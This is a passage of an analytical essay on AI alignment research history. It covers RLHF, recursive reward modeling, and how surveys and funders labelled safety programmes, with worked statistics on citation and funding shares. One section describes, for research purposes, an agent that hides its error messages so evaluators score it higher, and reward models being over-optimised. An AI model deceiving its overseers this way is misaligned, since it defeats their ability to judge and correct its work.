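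Suppose $A_2$ is learning to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so $A_1$ summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so a person can train $A_1$ without help. However, if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the novel, $A_2$ may handle that aspect in any way.

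The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For the second assumption, Leike and colleagues borrowed the complexity analogy from debate. The single-step method corresponds to a game with one move, and one level of recursion to a game with two, $\exists x\, \forall y\, \varphi(x, y)$, where $x$ is the agent's behaviour, $y$ is the assistant's contribution and $\varphi$ is the person's verdict. The analogy is loose because $\varphi$ must hold for every possible $y$, which fits a critic looking for flaws better than an assistant summarising a plot.

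Leike and colleagues saw recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. Its safety argument is a similar induction with a similar gap, because small mistakes by $A_1$ may lead to larger ones by $A_2$. They left open whether researchers could keep these errors bounded, and warned that success was not guaranteed.

The only experimental results in their paper were single-step ones from earlier work by Ibarz et al. (2018). In one, a new agent trained against a reward model that no longer received feedback, and its predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. None of the results involved one agent helping a person judge another. The recursive part of the programme was therefore still speculative, while the single-step method was ordinary deep learning with an unusual source of reward.

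### From Atari to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He also needed RLHF for his own plans. He had hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but he wrote that both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

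The language-model version arrived with Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model, with 774 million parameters. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations of a story to the original model's 86% of the time. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that the reward model happened to like, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

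$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a text $y$ ten times as likely as it was under the original model, the penalty is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The average penalty over the texts the model writes is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the original.

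The method also exposed a weakness in the labellers' judgments. After training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences.

OpenAI researchers then improved the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and later applied it to general instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and then rank the models' answers. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT, this extra training took less than 2% of the computation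 used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

Only the single step of the programme reached these products, in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model against the reward model. Parts of this step turned out to be optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers also use rewards that don't rely on a learned model of preferences, such as the automatic checks of reasoning models' answers that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes.

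The recursion had a much smaller effect. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) named it as a direct inspiration, along with amplification. The paper estimated that having people judge the summaries without the model's help would have cost over 50 times as much per example, but only about 5% of the book summaries matched human quality. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. This supports the idea that AI can help people evaluate AI, but it only partly tests the recursion, because the critics learned by imitating human-written criticisms rather than from a reward model.

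There is still little evidence that many levels of help work. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels et al. (2025) tested four games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones and found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank recursive reward modeling against debate and other methods for AI agents in real use.

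### Did RLHF mainly advance capabilities?

Christiano defended work on RLHF by arguing that researchers could not easily work on the harder problems of alignment until they had built the basic solution and seen how it fails. Debate and recursive reward modeling also use the same components. But he did not think all progress on RLHF counted as progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to justify each project by the failures it addresses.

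A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* said that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic answered that such conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over what the chatbot said.

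They disagreed less about the numbers. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up progress three to five times as much as the average AI investment. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few days.

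These are all guesses, and they depend mainly on what developers would have done without RLHF. InstructGPT's success does not settle this, because its training included both example answers and RLHF, and a comparison with GPT-3 cannot separate their effects. RLHF clearly made language models more useful, as Christiano intended. Whether that was worth the acceleration depends largely on how much it helps the harder alignment work, and the experiments with summaries and criticisms are only a start on that work.

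### Theory after the experiments

The comparison formula came from theory much older than RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it back to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on how people choose. But most of the theory about what happens when a capable system optimises a learned reward came after 2017.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the main danger with three possible answers to a question:

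| Answer | Initial probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound at first. But a model that maximises it always gives the third answer, which lowers average quality from the initial model's 0.74 to 0.4.

Gao et al. measured this effect in 2023. As training moved a model away from its starting point, true reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a mathematical explanation for the square root and added the amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain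 in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to $3.9\sigma$ and a million allow up to $5.4\sigma$. A thousand times as much data thus raises the ceiling by only 38%. In experiments where a large reward model stood in for people, a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

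*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless that reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A sufficiently constrained agent can still use the same reward to improve on the present.

Other theorists study what comparisons can reveal. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases alike. Suppose A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst. People prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time because they miss most of C's faults, and B to C 73% of the time. The majority is right about each pair, but the fitted model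 ranks B above A because B beats C by much more than A does. More data of the same kind would not correct this. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), when people have different preferences, comparisons of two answers also cannot reveal the mix of preferences, so researchers need rankings of at least three.

A third problem arises when people see only part of what an AI does. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) distinguishes the true expected reward $J$ from the reward that evaluators assign to what they observe:

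$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{obs}}(O(\tau))]$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happens when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $O(\tau)$ is the part people see. An agent that hides its error messages can raise $J_{\text{obs}}$ without raising $J$. Lang et al. formalised this kind of deception in 2024. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that in some cases the reward model should be given only what the person saw, so that it does not link their verdict to things they never noticed. According to *RLHS* (2025), similar failures occur when people see everything but cannot predict the consequences.

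### Separate labels

At the end of 2019, the single-step method was ML-grounded by all three tests, not a hybrid. Researchers reached their conclusions by experiment, the experiments studied trained neural networks, and the evidence included networks that had learned from real people. Using a statistical formula does not make the method theory-first, since nearly all machine learning uses such formulas.

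Recursive reward modeling was a hybrid. Its method was theory-first, because the case for it consisted of an analogy, imagined examples and two assumptions. Its target was ML-grounded, because it was a proposal for training deep reinforcement learning agents. Leike and colleagues noted, however, that most of the problems they discussed would also arise with other learning systems. The proposal had no experimental results of its own, so the evidence test could not classify it.

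Reward modeling and recursive reward modeling therefore need separate labels. Under a single label, either a working training method would count as partly speculative, or the recursive version would get credit for ChatGPT. Sorting the work by motive would also be misleading. The 2017 paper could look like part of a theoretical programme because Christiano wanted RLHF partly as a step towards amplification, but its results do not depend on amplification, and readers can check them all without knowing about it.

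## How have surveys and funders of the field labelled the four programmes?

Most people who have classified AI safety work sorted it by type of AI system, researchers' motives or some other principle, rather than into theory and machine learning. Anyone using their categories to measure the influence of theory therefore has to reclassify the work first. This is easy for agent foundations and ordinary reward modeling, but assistance games require the most judgment.

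### Open Philanthropy's comparison in 2017

Open Philanthropy was the main funder of AI safety research in the late 2010s. In explaining a grant to MIRI, it called agent foundations "highly theoretical" and mentioned MIRI's machine-learning agenda separately, so it did not give the whole institute one label. Daniel Dewey (2017), who ran the funder's work on risks from advanced AI, gave a talk about its plans in which he divided the field into misalignment risks and strategic risks, which depend on how influential people and organisations react to AI. Agent foundations and all four programmes fall under misalignment risks in that division.

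Dewey made a finer distinction the same year, when he published his assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This work, the core of agent foundations, aims to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

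Dewey compared MIRI's research with "learning to reason from humans", which means training a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. He took the idea largely from Christiano's writing, but had a broader group of approaches in mind. He was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

One of his reasons was that he could not find a case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. The best-known such description is AIXI, a formal model of a perfect reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. Soares thought Bayesian probability was a better example of basic theory that helps machine learning.

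Dewey also relied on seven computer science professors and a graduate student, who had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Their reviews suggested that the work would do little to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He thought MIRI's approach, once mature, would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if researchers did little else, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. He still wanted to fund some of the work, partly because few others would.

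The first experiments on amplification were a year away, and Dewey admitted that his arguments for learning to reason from humans were loose. By the method test, he was comparing two kinds of theory. He distinguished them by target, with one about ideal reasoners and the other "a good fit with today's AI research". MIRI also treated them as different, and its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to explanations of why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions.

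Christiano thought the two had more in common than this suggests. In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, he argued that a full solution to agent foundations would also solve the amplification step, because MIRI would have to break thinking into steps simple enough for a computer to carry out, while amplification only needs steps that a person can carry out. He added that MIRI's formal models of learning had reliability problems much like those of machine learning. A commenter doubted that solving agent foundations would solve the amplification step, pointing out that a theory of how to pursue a given utility function does not tell a person who has no utility function how to split up a question.

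One possibility raised in the same discussion was that the assessors' backgrounds had affected the result. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers for its MIRI grant, including Christiano and Amodei, all had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. The reply was that Christiano had started out working on MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside the institute.

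Assistance games fit neither side of Dewey's comparison. He noted that researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were working on how to specify values and how to make machines accept correction, both of which MIRI had also proposed as topics. He took their interest as evidence that academics had reasons for ignoring agent design beyond MIRI's status as an outsider. This places the Berkeley work outside agent design, but assistance games were not yet ML-grounded either.

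### Six ways to sort the field

Surveys divide the field in very different ways. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) has one section on problems with AGI and another on design ideas for making it safe. A formal model and a training method can both be design ideas, so these headings don't separate theory from machine learning.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) covers only proposals to build advanced AI directly through machine learning, and leaves out the search for a fundamentally different approach to AI. Eight of the eleven proposals come from the programmes discussed here: five versions of amplification, and one each for debate, recursive reward modeling and "narrow" reward modeling. Assistance games have no heading of their own, but Hubinger did not claim to cover every proposal, so the omission does not imply a judgment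 of them.

Hubinger assessed the proposals by argument, without training any models. For each one, he asked whether people would want a model to pursue the training objective (outer alignment), whether training would produce a model that actually pursues it (inner alignment), whether the training would be affordable, and whether the resulting AI would be useful enough. For amplification, the outer alignment question becomes whether HCH, Christiano's endless tree of people consulting each other, is itself aligned. Hubinger was then a research fellow at MIRI. His overview would therefore count as theory if classified by method or by employer, although every proposal in it is about trained systems.

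Andrew Critch, who had worked on agent foundations himself, sorted ten research areas in 2020 by how many humans and AI systems they involve. Scalable oversight was not one of the ten. Agent foundations involves one AI system and no humans, while human–robot interaction and preference learning each involve one human and one AI system. Critch's examples of human–robot interaction include the 2016 paper on CIRL, and his examples of preference learning include the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. He gave human–robot interaction 6 out of 10 for helping to prevent an existential catastrophe, agent foundations 3 and preference learning 1. He scored preference learning low because he expected companies to use it mainly to sell things.

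Critch's examples of agent foundations also include a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others about the goals that training might produce inside a machine-learning system. So even the category people most readily equate with theory includes work that is ML-grounded by target.

In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Neel Nanda sorted the field by researchers' motivations. He classed amplification, debate and assistance games as "agendas to build safe AGI", although he described assistance games as more of a change in perspective than a set of technical details. Reward modeling has no heading of its own. When asked how resources were divided, he said he mostly counted the big companies' RLHF work as a response to the threat "you get what you measure", in which AI systems pursue something easy to measure instead of what people want. He put most of MIRI's work under "de-confusion", meaning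 clarifying concepts such as intelligence and values. He warned that much of the field fits more than one of his categories.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) used an algorithm to sort publications into five clusters, without giving it any categories in advance. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, were among the most prominent authors in a cluster called agent alignment. Christiano was prominent in two others, tool alignment and value alignment.

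*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adds examples to these clusters. Agent alignment, which the survey labels "empirical", covers systems trained to act in an environment, usually through reinforcement learning. Its examples include reward learning and assistance games. Tool alignment covers systems that classify, predict or generate, and it includes language models and scalable oversight. Work on theoretical frameworks has a separate cluster.

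*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts its entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* in a large family called black-box safety, which covers work on understanding and controlling how current models behave, including the post-training that AI companies do on their models. However, the first aim listed in the entry is to "formalize" how assistants learn what people prefer. Its five recent outputs include AssistanceZero, which trained networks in a game like Minecraft, and a paper on assistance games in which the players see only part of what happens. The review puts scalable oversight in another family, "Make AI solve it", along with its entry *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025). An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, gave each piece of work exactly one place and called the result "plenty subjective".

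The most recent classification is in a 2026 database of 323 events in the history of AI safety. It groups research directions into four families, of which "foundations and strategy" and "technical safety" are relevant here.

| | Hubinger | Critch | Nanda | *Ten Hard Problems* | Shallow Review, 2025 | Event database, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | No heading | Human–robot interaction | Agendas to build safe AGI | Agent alignment | Black-box safety | Foundations and strategy |
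| Iterated amplification | Current machine learning | No area | Agendas to build safe AGI | Tool alignment | Make AI solve it | Technical safety |
| Debate | Current machine learning | No area | Agendas to build safe AGI | Tool alignment | Make AI solve it | Technical safety |
| Reward modeling | Current machine learning | Preference learning | Addressing threats | Agent alignment | Black-box safety | Technical safety |
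| Sorted by | How people would build the AI | Number of humans and AI systems | Motivation | Type of AI system | Way of making models safer | Research direction |

In the last three columns, the labels for amplification and debate are those of scalable oversight, the wider area to which both belong.

### Why assistance games divide the surveys

Reward modeling is the easiest of the four programmes to label. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats reward learning as one of three areas of AI safety, alongside robustness and interpretability. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four papers it regards as having defined technical alignment. One is the 2017 paper on human preferences, and the other three are about training language models to be good assistants.

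Amplification and debate are also classified consistently, which is more surprising. None of the six classifications groups them with agent foundations, although in 2019 the case for both rested mostly on argument. A survey that used the method test would have put them on the theory side. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that coded 85 papers in full, comes closest to using it. It distinguishes "theory proposals", which argue for a way of thinking about the problem, from papers that develop a particular technique. By this standard, Christiano's essay on HCH would be a theory proposal and the 2018 paper with the shuffling puzzles would be a technique paper. Most surveys instead group work by subject, and both amplification and debate are plainly about training AI systems.

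The surveys disagree most about where to place assistance games. The event database groups them with agent foundations, *Ten Hard Problems* groups them with reward learning, and Nanda's overview groups them with amplification and debate. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) puts CIRL in its chapter on learning from feedback.

The target test explains most of this disagreement, because people can read the target of assistance games in two ways. The robot in the 2016 paper is an idealised player in a game, but it learns what somebody wants by watching them, which makes it sound like a trained agent. A reader who thinks of it that way will group assistance games with reward learning. The event database groups them with other work on what AI systems should value.

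Some of the remaining differences between labels reflect when the sources were published. The 2025 review's label passes the evidence test because the review covers recent work such as AssistanceZero, but the same label would have failed the test in 2019.

### The 2026 event database

In the database, "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while "technical safety" rose to about 60%. Its compiler describes this as a shift from philosophy to empirical work. "Foundations and strategy" contains agent foundations, forecasting, general thinking about global risks, and value learning, the direction that includes the Berkeley centre. "Technical safety" includes RLHF and scalable oversight.

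This looks like a case in which one disputed label could change the result, but moving value learning to technical safety would probably leave both percentages as they are. The first period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them. The database's account of those years mentions six that fit the family:

- the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford (2005)
- MIRI's turn to AI risk, which the database counts as its founding (2005)
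- the founding of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011)
- the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (2013)
- the founding of the Foundational Research Institute (2013)
- MIRI's switch from public outreach to mathematics (2013)

None of these is about value learning, and the Berkeley centre did not open until 2016. The database's value-learning events had stopped by 2021, so there should be none to reclassify in 2024–2026. The label therefore matters only for the years in between. Those include 2016 to 2019, when the four programmes began, so it could still change an account of that period.

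The small number of early events is a bigger problem. With nine events, reclassifying one changes the share by 11 percentage points, so moving one of the six to another category would have lowered the headline figure to 56%.

The family is also too broad to measure theory-first research. Four of the six early events are the founding of institutes that studied risks to humanity in general. The other two belong to MIRI, so agent foundations accounts for two of the nine events, or 22%. The database's events before 2013 are all foundings of organisations and include no papers, so the 67% is very weak evidence of how the first alignment researchers worked.

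The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how many were recorded in the database, not how many happened. The database covers recent years much more thoroughly. The growth of research on language models is enough to show a broad shift towards experiments, but the size of the fall from 67% to 6% is not good evidence of how much theory there was at the start.

### Agreement between raters

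A common way to check a classification is to have two people label the same papers without consulting each other. The share of papers on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because two people who guessed at random would also agree on some papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

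Take an invented example with 20 papers. Each rater calls ten papers "theory" and ten "ML", and they agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. By chance, both would say "theory" for a quarter of the papers ($0.5 \times 0.5$) and "ML" for another quarter, so $p_e = 0.5$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.4.$$

The raters have covered only 40% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The correction for chance matters more when one label is rare. Suppose that each rater calls only two of the 20 papers "theory" and that they agree on 18. Agreement is 90%, but chance alone would give $0.1^2 + 0.9^2$, or 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44. The raters agree on only one of the three papers that either of them called theory. Most recent AI safety research is about trained models, so a tally of it could easily look more reliable than it is.

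Kappa also assumes that each rater gives every paper exactly one label. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which covers 497 papers, annotators could give a paper several labels for what the AI is supposed to be aligned with. Anyone who allows both "theory" and "ML" on the same paper needs a different measure of agreement or has to calculate kappa separately for each label.

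Even a correctly calculated kappa does not show whether a disagreement affects the count. In the first example, the raters disagree on six papers. If these are careless mistakes, three in each direction, both raters still count ten theory papers. Suppose instead that seven of the 20 papers are clearly theory, seven are clearly machine learning and six are hybrids, such as early papers on amplification and debate. One rater uses the method test and calls all six hybrids theory, while the other uses the target test and calls them all machine learning. They again agree on 14 papers, and kappa is about 0.45, almost the same as before. But one rater counts 13 theory papers and the other counts seven, so the share of theory is either 65% or 35%.

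Neither of these raters has made a mistake, and more careful reading would not bring their totals closer together.

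## How far do counts of citations, money and staff before 2020 depend on the label?

The effect of the labels depends on how much of the field is hybrid. Suppose a tally contains an amount $T$ of theory-first work, $H$ of hybrid work and $M$ of ML-grounded work, measured in papers, citations, dollars or people. Depending on the labelling rule, theory's share lies between

$$\frac{T}{T+H+M} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{T+H}{T+H+M}.$$

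Counting the hybrids as theory rather than ML-grounded work raises theory's share by $H/(T+H+M)$, the hybrids' own share of the total. If hybrids make up a tenth of the total, relabelling them can change theory's share by at most ten percentage points.

### Four labelling rules

| Rule | Theory's share | ML's share |
|---|---|---|
| All hybrids count as ML | $T/(T+H+M)$ | $(H+M)/(T+H+M)$ |
| Half of each hybrid counts on each side | $(T+\tfrac{1}{2}H)/(T+H+M)$ | $(\tfrac{1}{2}H+M)/(T+H+M)$ |
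| All hybrids count as theory | $(T+H)/(T+H+M)$ | $M/(T+H+M)$ |
| Hybrids form their own class | $T/(T+H+M)$ | $M/(T+H+M)$ |

Theory's share is the same whether hybrid work has its own class or all counts as ML. A reader told that 40% of a field was theory therefore can't tell whether the other 60% was all ML or included hybrids.

Theory has a majority under every rule only if $T > H + M$, and ML only if $M > T + H$. When $H$ is larger than the difference between $T$ and $M$, which side is ahead depends on the rule. Ratios vary more than shares. With four theory papers, three hybrids and three ML papers, theory's share ranges from 40% to 70%, while the ratio of theory to ML papers ranges from 0.67 to 2.33.

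All this assumes people agree on which items are hybrids. If they don't, $H$ must include every disputed item, which widens the range.

### The TAI database

At the end of 2020, Riedel and Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world on a very large scale. Its core is about 360 formally written items from 2016 to 2020, associated with 17 organisations that work at least partly on safety.

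The database has only two subject labels, "technical" and "meta" (forecasting, governance and strategy). Agent foundations, decision theory, amplification and robustness all count as technical. Anyone who wants to know theory's share has to relabel the technical papers.

Some of the database's other rules affect the result before the labels are applied. If several organisations supported a paper, they share credit for it and its citations equally. The 2017 paper on human preferences came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, so each company would get half, regardless of which did more of the work. Riedel and Deibel also left out papers that people would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI, and they acknowledge that judging motives is subjective.

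Their analysis excludes blog posts because their coverage of them was haphazard, and this leaves out most of the argument for amplification. The choice of format can even reverse a trend. Formal technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but with web content included, the count rose from 125 to 161.

Dates also affect the counts. The database lists a published article under its publication date, even if a preprint appeared years earlier. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper co-written by Soares, was available by 2017 but is listed under 2020, so a tally that stops at the end of 2019 would exclude it.

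MIRI's output is the hardest to count. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI announced near the end of 2018 that it would keep its research private by default. For 2020, Riedel and Deibel found only some MIRI blog posts and old preprints that had since come out in print. A fall in MIRI's publications after 2018 is therefore poor evidence that its researchers were doing less theory.

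### Ten well-known papers

A short fixed list makes it easier to see what the labels do. Ten prominent works from before 2020 are:

- *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved
- the agent foundations agenda (2014)
- the CIRL paper (2016)
- the off-switch game (2016)
- the amplification paper with the shuffling puzzles (2018)
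- the debate paper (2018)
- the paper on learning from human preferences (2017)
- the recursive reward modeling paper (2018)
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)
- *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents

If each paper takes the label its programme had at the end of 2019, the first four papers are theory-first, those on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are hybrids, and the other three are ML-grounded. Labeling the programmes differently changes the ranges.

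| How the ten papers are labelled | $T$, $H$, $M$ | Hybrids to ML | Half each | Hybrids to theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By programme, as of 2019 | 4, 3, 3 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Assistance games also hybrid | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All four programmes hybrid | 2, 6, 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Each paper on its own contents | 4, 2, 4 | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The range is narrowest in the last row because the amplification paper is ML-grounded when judged separately from the essays around it. The range is widest when all four programmes are called hybrids, with theory making up anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the list. These percentages are not estimates for the field, because the ten papers are famous and not a representative sample.

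### One or two papers can decide a citation count

So far every paper has counted equally, but a citation count weights each paper by how often it is cited. Riedel and Deibel warn that papers on the borderline of the subject can dominate the totals because they have wider audiences.

*Concrete Problems* is the paper most likely to dominate the citation count. Suppose the other nine papers had equal numbers of citations. If all hybrids count as theory, seven of them are on the theory side, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the preferences paper are on the ML side with *Concrete Problems*. ML then has a majority of the citations if *Concrete Problems* has more than five times as many as each of the others. Above that ratio, ML has the majority under every rule for labelling the hybrids.

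The preferences paper can have an even larger effect, because people disagree about its label. Suppose that it and *Concrete Problems* each have ten times as many citations as each of the other eight papers. If the preferences paper is ML-grounded, theory's share lies between 14% and 25%. If it is a hybrid, the upper limit rises to 61%. These multiples are invented, but they show why a citation count should list its most-cited papers and their labels separately.

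The date of the count matters for the same reason. Google Scholar gave Riedel and Deibel a total for each paper without the dates of the citations, so anyone looking up the same papers today cannot subtract the recent ones. The 2026 event database records 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Many of these presumably cite the preferences paper, but their citations aren't evidence of what influenced researchers before 2020. The data snapshots Riedel and Deibel released from December 2020 are a better source for that period than present-day totals.

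A citation also doesn't show that one piece of work caused another. For example, the preferences paper's brief mention of assistance games would count as a citation of theory, although that theory did not shape the paper's method. Theory can also influence work without being cited. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had inspired, assisted or incubated other researchers, and had done much to publicise the problem of giving machines the right values. MIRI was writing about this problem in depth by 2001.

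### What the whole field spent

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimated the spending of organisations that explicitly worked on risks from superintelligent AI. He tried to count money in the year people did the work, not the year a funder announced the grant.

| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
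| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

In 2014 almost all the work took place at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in roughly equal shares. MIRI worked on agent foundations. The Oxford institute did a little technical work but mostly studied macrostrategy, or broad questions about humanity's long-term future. Theory-first research therefore made up about half of the field's spending, or nearly all of it if macrostrategy counts as theory. How hybrids are labelled has no effect on this large difference, because no hybrid programme existed yet.

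MIRI's budget gives a rough upper limit on agent foundations' share of spending in later years. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, or 50% of Farquhar's total for that year. Its projected spending for 2016 was $1.8–2 million, or 27–30%. MIRI's share fell because the rest of the field grew faster than its budget. More than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by then, many of them small projects funded by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit.

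Farquhar warned that his figures for companies were very rough. He assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. Several people had recently moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Such a move raises the company's spending, and a tally that labels money by employer would count it as a shift from theory to ML even if the person kept doing the same research.

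The 2026 event database puts Open Philanthropy's 2016 support for technical safety at $6.56 million, the same as Farquhar's total for the entire field. A reader who combined the two figures would conclude that Open Philanthropy funded the whole field. The match looks like a copying error, but it could be a coincidence, because Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants to MIRI and Berkeley add up to $6.06 million, which makes $6.56 million a plausible total for its awards that year. Most of that money was for later years, though, while Farquhar counted only spending in 2016. The database is also unreliable on the largest of these grants, which it lists as lasting two years when the funder's own page lists five.

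### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Grant pages are more reliable than field totals because they give exact amounts and reasons. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, Berkeley, Ought and OpenAI between 2016 and 2019 include money for all three kinds of work.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it after reviewing MIRI's papers. One of its reasons for making the smaller grant was that some of MIRI's staff had begun work on machine learning. It also meant the grant partly as thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the money as support for both of its agendas.

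In 2017, Open Philanthropy followed with a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed *Logical Induction* very positively. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought there was now a much stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It then gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

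These three grants total $6.90 million. A separate grant of $150,000 went to a MIRI programme that, according to Open Philanthropy, paid programmers and others while they changed careers. That grant funded neither theory nor ML research, and including it would hardly change the shares.

### The grants to Berkeley and Ought

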